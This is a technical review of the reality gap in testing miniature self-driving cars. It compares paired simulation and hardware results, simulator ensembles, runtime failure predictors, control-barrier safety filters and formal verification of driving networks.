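Transfer experiments compare a policy's driving on hardware with its driving in simulation, and a close match does not show that the policy drives well. For example, a policy that runs over every rubber duck both in simulation and on the physical track has transferred perfectly. A reality gap can also be beneficial, since a robot that drives more slowly on a real floor than in simulation may be safer.

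The usual scores also reward risky driving. Kalapos and colleagues' randomised policy did better on survival time and total distance even though it strayed into the wrong lane. This had no consequences on an empty track, but it could have caused collisions with oncoming robots. A policy that completes its laps near the edge of the lane has little room for error when there is glare, a weak battery or a slightly different robot.

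Physical tests cover few situations even when they include many runs. Yao and colleagues did ten obstacle runs on each of the two physical maps, five with each of two obstacle arrangements, so they tested four arrangements in total.

Methods that use real data tie the result even more closely to one place. ReDRAW's simulator reconstructed the test room, and its correction came from drives there. Siegert and colleagues remeasure the tyres' grip before training on each new floor. Replacing the robot, rearranging the furniture or polishing the floor can reopen the reality gap, and the earlier result does not indicate how wide it will be. To estimate how often a transferred policy fails, a researcher would have to stop adjusting it and test it with robots, tracks and lighting that were not used in its development.

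## Whether failures found in simulation occur on the physical miniature

A policy that leaves the road in simulation may drive well on the physical car, and the reverse also happens. To measure how often the results differ, researchers run paired tests with the same road and disturbance, once in the car's digital twin and once on the physical track.

### The four outcomes of a paired test

When the simulated and physical cars run the same scenario, both may pass or both may fail. A failure only in simulation is a false alarm, and a failure only on the physical car is a missed failure. Comparing overall failure rates can't replace counting these paired outcomes. If 10 of 100 scenarios fail in simulation and 10 fail on the physical car, the rates are identical, but the failures may be in 20 different scenarios.

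A false alarm wastes engineers' time, because they look for a fault in the policy when the fault is in the simulator. They may even reject a policy that drives well. A missed failure is usually worse, because the car crashes unexpectedly. It is also harder to find, because testers naturally repeat simulated failures on hardware, which exposes false alarms, while missed failures are hidden among the tests that passed in simulation. A stricter pass mark in simulation catches more of these failures but also produces more false alarms.

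Simulated and physical results can also differ by chance. If a car fails a scenario in half of its runs, both in simulation and on hardware, a simulated run and a physical run will have different outcomes half the time, even if the simulator is perfect. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a reality gap.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies, mostly of full-size driving systems. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, but only eight reported how often the system passed or a person had to take over. The review calls for shared sets of paired tests that report all four outcomes.

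### 642 laps with a Donkey Car and its twin

Stocco and colleagues published an early paired study in 2021, using a 1:16 Donkey Car and three existing network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained each design once on simulated images and once on real ones, then tested each resulting network in the surroundings it was trained for. A difference between the paired results can therefore come from the surroundings or from the training.

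In normal driving, the steering commands had almost the same distribution in simulation and on hardware, but the trajectories differed for all three designs. The physical cars corrected their course more often and more sharply. A distribution shows how often each steering angle occurs but not when, so if the same commands reach the wheels a tenth of a second late, the distribution stays the same but the car takes a different path. The difference in position was large for Chauffeur and negligible for Epoch. Some of this difference may be measurement error, since a network estimated the physical car's position from its camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

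Stocco and colleagues then corrupted the camera images while the cars drove, using 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths over 570 laps. Software added these effects, so the physical car never drove through real fog or rain. In another 72 laps, they added an adversarial pattern, calculated from the network's training images to push its steering to one side. The table gives the total failures across all three designs.

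| Disturbance | Laps in each environment | Failures in simulation | Failures on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All corruptions | 285 | 197 | 206 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 |

Corrupted images caused only slightly more failures on hardware than in simulation, and the increase came entirely from blur and from changes in brightness, contrast and colour. But the hardware failures were more serious. The physical cars left the track for good in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. In most of the other simulated failures, the car left the track briefly and recovered.

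With the adversarial pattern, Chauffeur failed eight of 12 simulated laps but none of its physical ones, while DAVE-2 failed every lap in both environments. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary too much for a fixed pattern to work reliably, and conclude that testers can study such attacks in simulation alone. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 36 pairs of laps, with one lap per setting in each environment.

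### What the ticks in the failure table mean

The study's table of matching failures has a tick for both simulation and reality in 165 of the 285 corruption tests. These ticks cannot mean that both cars passed, because only 79 of the physical laps were successful.

The ticks and crosses compare severity scores. A clean lap scores 0, a brief excursion 2 to 6, and leaving the track for good 11 to 15, with higher scores for failing earlier in the lap. Simulation and hardware scores were equal in 165 tests (58 per cent), worse on hardware in 76, and worse in simulation in 44. For the adversarial pattern, they were equal in 20 tests and worse in simulation in the other 16.

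Equal severity is a strict standard, since two cars that leave the track one bend apart count as a mismatch. Pass/fail results can be estimated from the study's other counts, though only roughly, because its totals differ slightly between tables. Of 86 corruption tests that passed in simulation, 61 also passed on hardware and 25 failed. Since 79 physical laps passed in total, about 18 of the tests that failed in simulation passed on hardware, and about 181 failed on both.

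Simulation and the physical car gave the same result in about 85 per cent of the tests. Two unrelated sets of results with the same failure rates would match in about 59 per cent by chance, so the simulator was informative. Even so, 29 per cent of the tests that passed in simulation failed on the physical car.

### Choosing physical tests by the simulator's uncertainty

Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to predict which tests that passed in simulation would fail on hardware. They ran each simulated image through the network 64 times, switching off a different random part of it each time. If the steering predictions vary widely, the network is uncertain. They used this measure to choose which tests to run on hardware, though it can also serve as a live alarm during a drive.

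Stocco and colleagues evaluated a rule that would repeat a test on hardware only if it passed in simulation with uncertainty above the median. They had run all 86 of the passing tests on hardware anyway, so they could check what the rule would have missed. It selected 42 tests, of which 21 failed on hardware. Of the 44 it skipped, four failed, whereas skipping 44 at random would have missed about 13 failures.

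The study reports 5 per cent missed failures, which is four out of all 86 tests. Those four are 16 per cent of the 25 physical failures. In all four, the car left the track for good, which happened in only 21 tests, so the rule missed 19 per cent of the most serious failures. The study also overstates the time saved, giving about 13 hours at five minutes per test, when 44 tests of that length take 3.7 hours. The threshold came from the same simulated drives used to evaluate the rule, and another track might need a different one.

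### Vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests

When a simulated test and a physical test disagree, two intermediate kinds of test help to separate the perception gap from the actuation gap.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car drives across a real floor but receives simulated sensor data. A tracking system measures its position, and the simulator moves the virtual car to the same place and renders the view from there. The policy responds to that view, and its commands go to the physical car. The car's motion is real, but obstacles can be simulated so that hitting them does no damage. In *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Zhang, Badakis and colleagues (2025) used miniature cars because full-size ones need a lot of space and money.

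In mixed-reality testing, the car uses its own sensors, and software adds simulated objects to their data. For a camera, for example, the simulator renders only an obstacle, and the software pastes it over the real image. For a depth sensor, the software keeps the smaller of the real and simulated distances at each pixel, so that nearer objects hide more distant ones. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines physical robots with virtual vehicles in this way, partly because virtual vehicles make it easy to enlarge an experiment.

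In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared both methods with pure simulation and with fully physical tests. They used a Donkey Car with a camera and a depth sensor, and tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a DAVE-2 network that steered by camera images and was trained on 50 laps of real driving. Unlike in the earlier study, the same network drove in every kind of test. The modular system got its own position from the tracking system, grouped the depth readings into obstacles, planned a path around them and followed it. Both systems always ran on the same workstation, which kept computing delays similar.

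In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections with plenty of room to react. In the hard one, an obstacle stood in a bend and another just after it. The third took place in a room that was not in the network's training data and had a different floor, narrower lane markings and a cluttered background. The table shows failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

| System and scenario | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Physical |
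|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the hard scenario, simulation produced a false alarm about the end-to-end system every time. Using the physical car with simulated images did not reduce the false alarms, but using real images with inserted obstacles (mixed reality) did, which suggests that the simulated images were the cause. The network had trained only on real images, and the simulated ones matched them poorly. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, simulated images scored 0.21 against real images of the same obstacles, while mixed-reality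 images scored 0.93. This comparison favors mixed reality because most of each image is real.

In the new room, simulation instead missed failures that occurred on hardware. The network completed every simulated run, but on hardware it left the road after 37 per cent of the track on average. Lambertenghi and colleagues think simulation missed these failures because its scenery stayed the same when the room changed. Mixed reality reproduced them because its background was the real room, so testers can use it to find problems with a particular room only if they have access to that room. The modular system coped with the change, probably because it did not use the camera.

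Mixed reality has its own errors. With a single obstacle, the outlines of the inserted and real obstacles overlapped by 68 to 90 per cent. With two obstacles, one to the left and one to the right, the overlap fell from 75 per cent at 40 centimetres to 29 per cent at 160 centimetres, probably because of lens distortion. Mixed reality is therefore least reliable for distant objects near the edge of the image.

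### Tracing the modular system's failures to perception

The modular system passed the hard scenario in all eight simulated runs but failed four of eight on hardware, colliding twice and leaving the road twice. To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the true obstacle positions. The car then completed all eight runs in simulation and all eight on hardware.

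Only the source of the obstacle positions had changed, so the planner and the motors evidently worked well enough when those positions were right. The simulated and physical paths also became much more alike, with the Fréchet distance between them falling from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. This distance is the shortest leash that would let two walkers, one on each path, go from start to finish. Part of the drop is automatic, because when a run ends early, its path stops far from the end of the other path.

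Given the same steering commands, the simulated car turned more tightly than the physical one. Its turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the physical car's averaged 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. This error alone did not cause a failure in this scenario.

It is not fully clear how the faults interact. A planner given the obstacles' true positions can react before they come into view, which leaves more time to compensate for a car that turns too wide. The physical car failed two of eight runs with simulated depth data, which should have made detection nearly ideal. In mixed reality, the obstacles' depth values were simulated, yet the system failed as often as in the physical tests. Errors in the depth readings of the surroundings may therefore have mattered as much as errors in detecting the obstacles.

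### How much the contrasts prove

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that differences at least this large would arise by chance. Suppose the end-to-end system's five failures in the hard scenario had fallen at random among its ten simulated and physical runs. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and only two of them put all the failures in one environment, so the probability of a split this extreme is 2/252, or about 0.008. The same calculation gives the other values.

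| Contrast | Failures in simulation | Failures on hardware | Calculation | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, hard | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2/252 | 0.008 |
| End-to-end, new room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2/20 | 0.10 |
| Modular, hard | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 140/1,820 | 0.08 |

Only the false alarm in the hard scenario meets the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The false alarm and the two missed failures are the three most striking of six comparisons between simulation and hardware. Dividing the threshold by six to correct for this lowers it to 0.0083, which the false alarm still just meets. Both missed failures, which matter more for safety, could be due to chance.

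The new-room result has a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs in each environment. A fourth run with the same outcome would have lowered it to 0.03. A p-value above 0.05 in such a small test is not evidence that simulation and hardware agree.

The value for the modular system is also only approximate, because Fisher's test assumes that the number of runs does not depend on their results, and Lambertenghi and colleagues continued the physical runs in this scenario until four had succeeded. The eighth and last run therefore had to be a success. Four of the first seven runs failed, so a failure rate of 50 per cent is probably a slight underestimate.

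The test with true obstacle positions has the same weakness. On hardware, the system failed four of eight runs with its own detection and none of eight with the true positions, which again gives a p-value of 0.08. Mixed reality and hardware each produced four failures in eight runs, but with so few runs the true failure rate in either could be anywhere between 16 and 84 per cent, so the match is less precise than it looks. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures are statistically compatible with both the simulated and the physical results.

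Fisher's test also assumes that runs are independent, which may not be true of repeated runs of one scenario or repeated laps of one track. Estimating how often simulation is wrong in general would require tests on many different roads and with many obstacle positions.

### A later test with 60 disturbances

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) tested more variations, using a Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track by camera. A search program placed up to ten small circles of noise on the camera image where they would change the steering most. From 600 such disturbances, the researchers chose 30 that had made the simulated robot leave the track and 30 that had not, and tried each one once on the physical robot.

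They ran every disturbance twice in simulation and compared both runs with the same physical result, so the 120 comparisons in the table rest on only 60 physical runs. The figures for Stocco and colleagues are the approximate ones for corrupted images.

| Outcome | Stocco and colleagues | Sohail and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both fail | about 181 | 58 |
| False alarm | about 18 | 3 |
| Missed failure | 25 | 28 |
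| Both pass | 61 | 31 |
| Simulated failures that recurred on hardware | 91% | 95% |
| Simulated passes that failed on hardware | 29% | 47% |

The studies agree that a disturbed image that causes a failure in simulation usually causes one on hardware too, but that a pass in simulation is a much less reliable predictor of a pass on hardware. The high recurrence rates are less impressive than they seem because, in both studies, 72 per cent of the physical tests failed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

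Sohail and colleagues report that 67 per cent of the physical failures also occurred in simulation. They selected equal numbers of simulated passes and failures, and the figure depends on that mix. About 70 per cent of all disturbances caused failures in simulation, and a selection with that proportion would have raised the figure to about 82 per cent. The share of simulated passes that fail on hardware does not depend on the mix, so it is easier to compare between studies.

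However, the simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the physical track was U-shaped with tighter turns, which left the robot less room to recover. The definitions of failure also differed. In simulation, the robot failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. The physical robot failed only when both front wheels crossed the line and the camera lost sight of it. Some of the 28 missed failures may therefore be due to the harder physical track rather than a flaw in the simulator.

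The result still casts doubt on whether simulation alone is enough for studying deliberate image disturbances. Stocco and colleagues found no adversarial test that had a worse result on hardware than in simulation, whereas Sohail and colleagues found many disturbances that were harmless in simulation but harmful on the physical robot. The two studies used different kinds of disturbance and different robots, so neither result is a general rule.

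### Combining two simulators

Using a second simulator is a cheaper check than using hardware. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, ran lane-following networks in BeamNG, which simulates how a vehicle's body deforms, and in Udacity's simulator, which treats it as rigid. They generated roads in each simulator, ran every road in both, and grouped the roads by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curvature. For each group, they multiplied the two failure probabilities:

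p_combined = p_BeamNG × p_Udacity

If the networks never fail on a group of roads in one simulator, the product is zero, whatever happens in the other. For example, on one group of roads with three bends, the networks failed only in the Udacity simulator, so the combined prediction was no failure, which was correct.

Biagiola and colleagues combined failure probabilities from two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, and checked the predictions against a third, the Donkey Car's digital twin, rather than the physical car. They tested three network designs, each trained in two ways. In four of the six cases, the combined probabilities correlated better with the twin's than either simulator's did alone. For DAVE-2 trained on simulated images, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. The combination also predicted failures best in four of the six cases, though not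 the same four.

Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin in place of the physical car by citing an earlier study, which found that steering commands in the twin matched those on the hardware. That study also found that the trajectories did not match, and a lane-following test depends on the trajectory.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure probabilities reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing failures. If a policy fails in 80 per cent of runs in one simulator and 10 per cent in the other, the product is 8 per cent. A tester more worried about missed failures could instead use the probability that the policy fails in at least one of two runs, one in each simulator. That probability is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82 per cent, but using it produces more false alarms.

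In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) used several simulators to search for difficult roads and favoured roads on which the simulators agreed. On average, 70 per cent of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators, compared with 65 per cent for the earlier combined method and 47 per cent for a search with one simulator. They call such failures valid but did not test them on a physical car.

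Agreement between simulators is most useful when they have different faults. If one calculates tyre grip badly and the other does not, their disagreement exposes the problem, but a fault they share goes unnoticed. The modular car's failures on hardware did not occur in a simulator with ideal depth readings, and a second simulator with equally ideal readings would probably have missed them too. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same general point in their 2026 review, where they say the reported benefits of combining simulators do not establish that simulators that agree with each other also agree with physical tests.

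## Detecting and preventing failures while the car drives

Testing cannot find every failure in advance, so researchers also develop methods to catch failures during a drive or rule them out beforehand. A failure predictor raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar or when repeated predictions of the steering angle disagree. A safety filter checks each command and replaces any that would take the car out of a set of safe states. Before the drive, formal verification computes every state the car can reach in a mathematical model. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that monitoring a running policy works for more complex systems than verification does but provides weaker guarantees.

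| | Failure predictor | Safety filter | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | an alarm | a corrected command | a proof about a model |
| Assumption about position | none | the estimate is nearly right | the car starts in a stated range |
| Assumption about sensors | unusual data precede failures | errors stay within a known margin | readings match the sensor model |
| Assumption about motion | the car can still react after the alarm | the car moves as the model predicts | the car moves as the model predicts |

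### Alarms for unfamiliar images

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced a predictor called SelfOracle. It works as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder to rebuild images from normal driving.
2. Calculate each image's reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to these errors.
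4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold so that a share ε of the fitted curve lies above it.
5. During a drive, average the errors of the last few images and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

The autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only familiar scenes, so fog or darkness raises its reconstruction error. The method needs no examples of failures and no access to the driving network.

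Stocco and Calzana tested it on 72 drives in Udacity's simulator, using three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions, from normal daylight to combinations such as fog with a day-night cycle. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. With ε at 5 per cent, one of the best versions predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77 per cent, and raised false alarms in 4.6 per cent of the windows from normal driving. In changed weather it raised 1,027 false alarms, so only 28 per cent of its alarms there were correct. With ε at 1 per cent, it predicted 56 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 0.2 per cent of normal windows. The paper's introduction pairs the 77 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but its results do not support that combination.

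SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did shortly before they happened. Stocco and Calzana suspect this is because the simulated weather changed gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car failed. SelfOracle may therefore have detected bad weather more than approaching failures.

An anomaly monitor checks whether a scene is unfamiliar, so it can also miss familiar dangers. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an anomaly monitor on a full-size Volkswagen triggered an emergency stop for a person lying in the road. In a second round, when the scene counted as known, the monitor neither raised an alarm nor stopped the car, although the person was just as much at risk. Another part of the system therefore has to brake for familiar dangers.

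### Alarms for disagreeing predictions

A badly trained policy can fail in familiar surroundings too. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compared SelfOracle with two measures of a driving network's uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which Stocco and colleagues had used to choose physical tests, runs one network repeatedly with different random parts switched off. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same images from different random starting parameters. As in EnsembleDAgger, the networks tend to disagree on unfamiliar images. If N predictions a₁ to a_N have the mean ā, the uncertainty is their variance:

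σ² = (1/N) Σ (aₙ − ā)²

Five predictions of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees have a variance of 0.4. Predictions of −6, −1, 2, 5 and 10 degrees have the same mean, 2 degrees, but a variance of 29.2.

The test covered 265 failures in the Udacity simulator, caused by bad weather or by deliberately faulty driving networks. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that the method predicted. The F₃ score combines the two and gives recall much more weight. All three are averages over alarms one, two and three seconds ahead of a failure.

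| Method | Precision | Recall | F₃ | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 12.8 ms |

SelfOracle did worst with the faulty networks, which drove in normal sunshine. Its recall on their failures was 41 per cent three seconds beforehand and 82 per cent one second beforehand, probably because the images became unusual only once the car had begun to stray. The ensemble of five averaged 92 per cent on the same failures.

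Grewal and colleagues ran newly trained networks on recordings of earlier drives by other networks. The results show that disagreement can reveal when a car is in trouble, but not that a faulty policy can detect its own faults. The precision figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes the false alarms as coming from normal driving in one place and from abnormal conditions in another.

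### Why a 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high

If a camera takes 20 images per second and a predictor raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal images, there will be a false alarm about every five seconds on average. If the errors are independent, a car that stops at every alarm has only a 0.2 per cent chance of completing a 30-second lap without stopping (0.99⁶⁰⁰). Reducing false alarms to one per hour would require a rate of one in 72,000 images.

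However, errors on successive images are rarely independent. If each false alarm came from a reflection that stayed in view for ten images, the same 1 per cent rate would produce a burst of alarms about every 50 seconds.

Smoothing over time removes brief errors. If the predictor raises an alarm only after three unusual images in a row, independent errors cause a false alarm only about once in 14 hours, and the alarm comes 0.1 seconds later. The ten-image reflection would still trigger it. A longer average would suppress more such reflections but take longer to respond to real danger. Suppose the reconstruction error is normally 1, the threshold is 2, and the error jumps to 3 when something goes wrong. An average over 20 images reaches the threshold ten images, or half a second, after the jump. At 1.4 metres per second, the car travels 70 centimetres in that time.

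The same trade-off arises in traffic. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup brake that waits for several consecutive scans before acting. In trials with crossing road users, it braked in 1.12 per cent of the cases that needed no braking, but in only 76 per cent of the cases where a collision could have been avoided. With a narrow obstacle such as a pedestrian, the danger signal became strong enough only when the car was already close.

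The survey *Physical AI* (2026) defines lead time as the time between an alarm and the failure. It also points out that an alarm isn't false just because someone acted on it and prevented the failure. When an alarm stops the car, testers therefore need another way to find out what would have happened, such as continuing the drive in a simulator.

### Failure predictors on miniature hardware

In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) connected an out-of-distribution detector to the motors of a physical Duckiebot. The robot followed a lane towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away. An autoencoder trained mostly on images of clear roads scored each camera image by how unusual its compressed code was, and a high score stopped the wheels. The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs.

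In the other five, at least one image taken before the collision scored above the threshold, but the robot hit the obstacle before the detector finished scoring it. The detector took a median of about 0.54 seconds per image on the robot's Raspberry Pi, and between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds for the last two images before each collision.

Yuhas and colleagues set the threshold so low that one normal image in five scored above it. If these errors were independent, a robot on an empty road would stop for no reason about every 2.7 seconds. All 40 runs had an obstacle, so the success rate doesn't measure how common such stops would be. Still, 20 of the 35 stops came within 20 centimetres of the obstacle, which suggests that the detector was responding to it.

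Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, tested several measures for detecting faults on a physical Donkey Car. They used four faults: darkness, blur, random errors in the commands, and delays with frozen images. They measured how often an image from a faulty drive scored higher than one from a normal drive, where guessing gives 0.5. Reconstruction error averaged 0.83 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.49, although the two had been about equal in the simulator study. The hardware may not explain this difference, because Mao and colleagues applied dropout to a network that predicts whether the car will stay near its line, not to the driving policy.

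Reconstruction error also detected the faulty commands and the delays, with scores of about 0.81, even though neither corrupts individual images. These faults were detectable because they made the car stray, so its camera took images from unusual positions. This method therefore needs no separate motion monitor, but it detects such faults only after the car has begun to drive badly.

The car was still close enough to its line in 63 per cent of the dark images, so stopping for every one would often have been unnecessary. Mao and colleagues instead used the anomaly score to lower the predicted probability of safe driving. This gave an average gap of 0.116 between predicted and actual safety, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. They calculated these probabilities after the drives and have not yet used them to control the car.

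### Safety filters

A safety filter needs a function h of the car's state that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the boundary of the safe set. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2023), in *Towards Safety Assured End-to-End Vision-Based Control for Autonomous Racing*, use the control barrier condition

ḣ ≥ −γ h

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all.

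For a lane of width L, let x be the car's distance to the left of the middle. The functions for the two edges are L/2 − x and L/2 + x. If the policy could choose the sideways speed u directly, the conditions would be

−γ (L/2 + x) ≤ u ≤ γ (L/2 − x)

In a lane 0.8 metres wide, a car 0.3 metres left of the middle is 0.1 metres from the edge. With γ = 2 per second, the filter lets it move left at up to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 metres per second. A command of 0.1 metres per second passes unchanged, while a command of 0.5 is reduced to 0.2. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 metres per second, the distance to the edge shrinks from 10 centimetres to 1.4 after one second but never reaches zero. This calculation treats the car as a point, so a real filter also has to allow for the car's width.

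Steering changes a real car's heading first, then its sideways speed, and then its position. Kalaria and colleagues therefore use a version of the condition that includes the second and third derivatives of h. Their filter chooses the command closest to the policy's that satisfies this condition. It is allowed to violate the condition for a penalty, so it does not guarantee that the car stays within the lane boundary. No filter can make a car turn more tightly than its wheels allow. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, treats such limits separately.

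Kalaria and colleagues trained a 1:10 car with DAgger, using one network to produce the commands and another to estimate the car's lane position from camera images. With the filter, the car completed its laps from the fourth training round onwards. Without it, the car needed six rounds to learn to follow the centre line and nine to learn a faster line near the edges. They report one result per round, so the exact number of rounds saved is uncertain.

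Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, trained a network to find the safe set. It estimates a value V, the smallest safety margin the car will have if it reacts as well as possible to the worst disturbances. Training works backwards from the last time step:

V(x, k) = min(ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′, k + 1))

Here x is the car's whole state, ℓ its current safety margin, u the command, d the disturbance and x′ the next state. If a car is moving too fast to avoid a nearby wall, V is negative even while ℓ is still positive.

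A physical model car with this filter completed ten laps without a collision, at up to 1.5 metres per second. Without the filter, the car collided three times in the first lap. The unfiltered controller followed the racing line at maximum speed, so the test shows that the filter can prevent collisions when the controller drives recklessly. Ten laps are too few to establish a low failure rate.

### When position, sensors or tyres differ from the model

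In the lane example, an estimate that places the car 5 centimetres too far right lets it drive up to 5 centimetres over the left edge. The designer can shrink the safe set to compensate, but only if they know the largest possible error. Feng and colleagues had to use motion capture because the position estimate from the car's own laser scanner drifted at higher speeds, so their ten laps tested the filter with much better position data than the car could have produced on its own.

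In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022), even roughly correct estimates of lane position helped keep a full-size car on the road in sharp turns. *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing* (2026) instead defines h directly from laser distances for an F1TENTH car. According to the paper, this gives up the usual guarantee that the car stays in the safe set. The remaining guarantee covers only the current moment and the surroundings as the scanner measures them.

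A safety filter that ignores the limits of tyre grip can fail even when the car's position is known exactly. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) simulated an F1TENTH car whose tyres had limited grip. With a filter designed for a simpler model without this limit, the car crashed or left the track in 29 to 35 per cent of drives. With a planner and no filter, it did so in one of 200 drives at 3.5 metres per second.

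A filter can also be safe but too cautious. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compared filters in 1,000 simulated F1TENTH races each. With a filter designed only to avoid collisions, 98.2 per cent of races were safe, but the car got stuck behind slower cars and overtook once per race. With a filter also designed to get ahead and stay there, 98.0 per cent of races were safe and the car overtook 9.6 times per race.

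### Verifying a controller before it drives

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, verified neural networks that steered an F1TENTH car through hallways with right-angled turns. The networks received laser distances, and the car drove at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 metres per second. The property to prove was that the car would never come within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second drive. The verification program, Verisig, worked as follows:

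1. Divide the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into slices at most half a centimetre wide.
2. For each slice, calculate the range of distances that each laser beam could measure.
3. Calculate the range of steering commands the network could give for those distances.
4. Use a bicycle model to calculate every state the car could reach by the next time step.
5. Repeat for the whole drive and check the distance to the walls.

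Verisig rounds each range outwards, so the result contains every state the model can reach and some that it cannot. If all of these states are safe, Verisig has proved the property. If some are unsafe, the car may still be safe, because the rounding may have added those states.

The ranges can grow quickly. A beam that meets a wall 75 centimetres to the side at an angle of 10 degrees measures 4.3 metres, but at 11 degrees it measures 3.9 metres, so one degree of uncertainty about the heading becomes 40 centimetres of uncertainty about the distance. Near a corner, a beam might hit either of two walls, and Verisig has to analyse both cases.

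Verisig verified seven of the 12 networks that used 21 beams, taking more than an hour per slice on average. It almost completed the proof for one network with 41 beams and failed with 61. The real scanner has 1,081 beams. About a tenth of the computing time went to the networks, and the rest went to the models of the car and scanner.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the physical car ten times with each of the 12 networks in a hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than staying 30 centimetres away.

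| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 (91%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in the covered hallway, but the unverified networks did equally well there. The training algorithm made a much larger difference. Without covers, the six networks trained with the TD3 algorithm were safe in 54 of 60 runs, while the six trained with the older DDPG algorithm were safe in 22. Two of the DDPG networks had passed verification, but one had no safe runs out of ten and the other had two.

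The proofs were correct for a model that did not include reflected beams. A reflected beam makes a wall look like open space, and a follow-up paper, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), describes the resulting false gaps in the scans. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams near the turn in simulation, one of the verified DDPG networks was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. They could not train a network that tolerated such errors.

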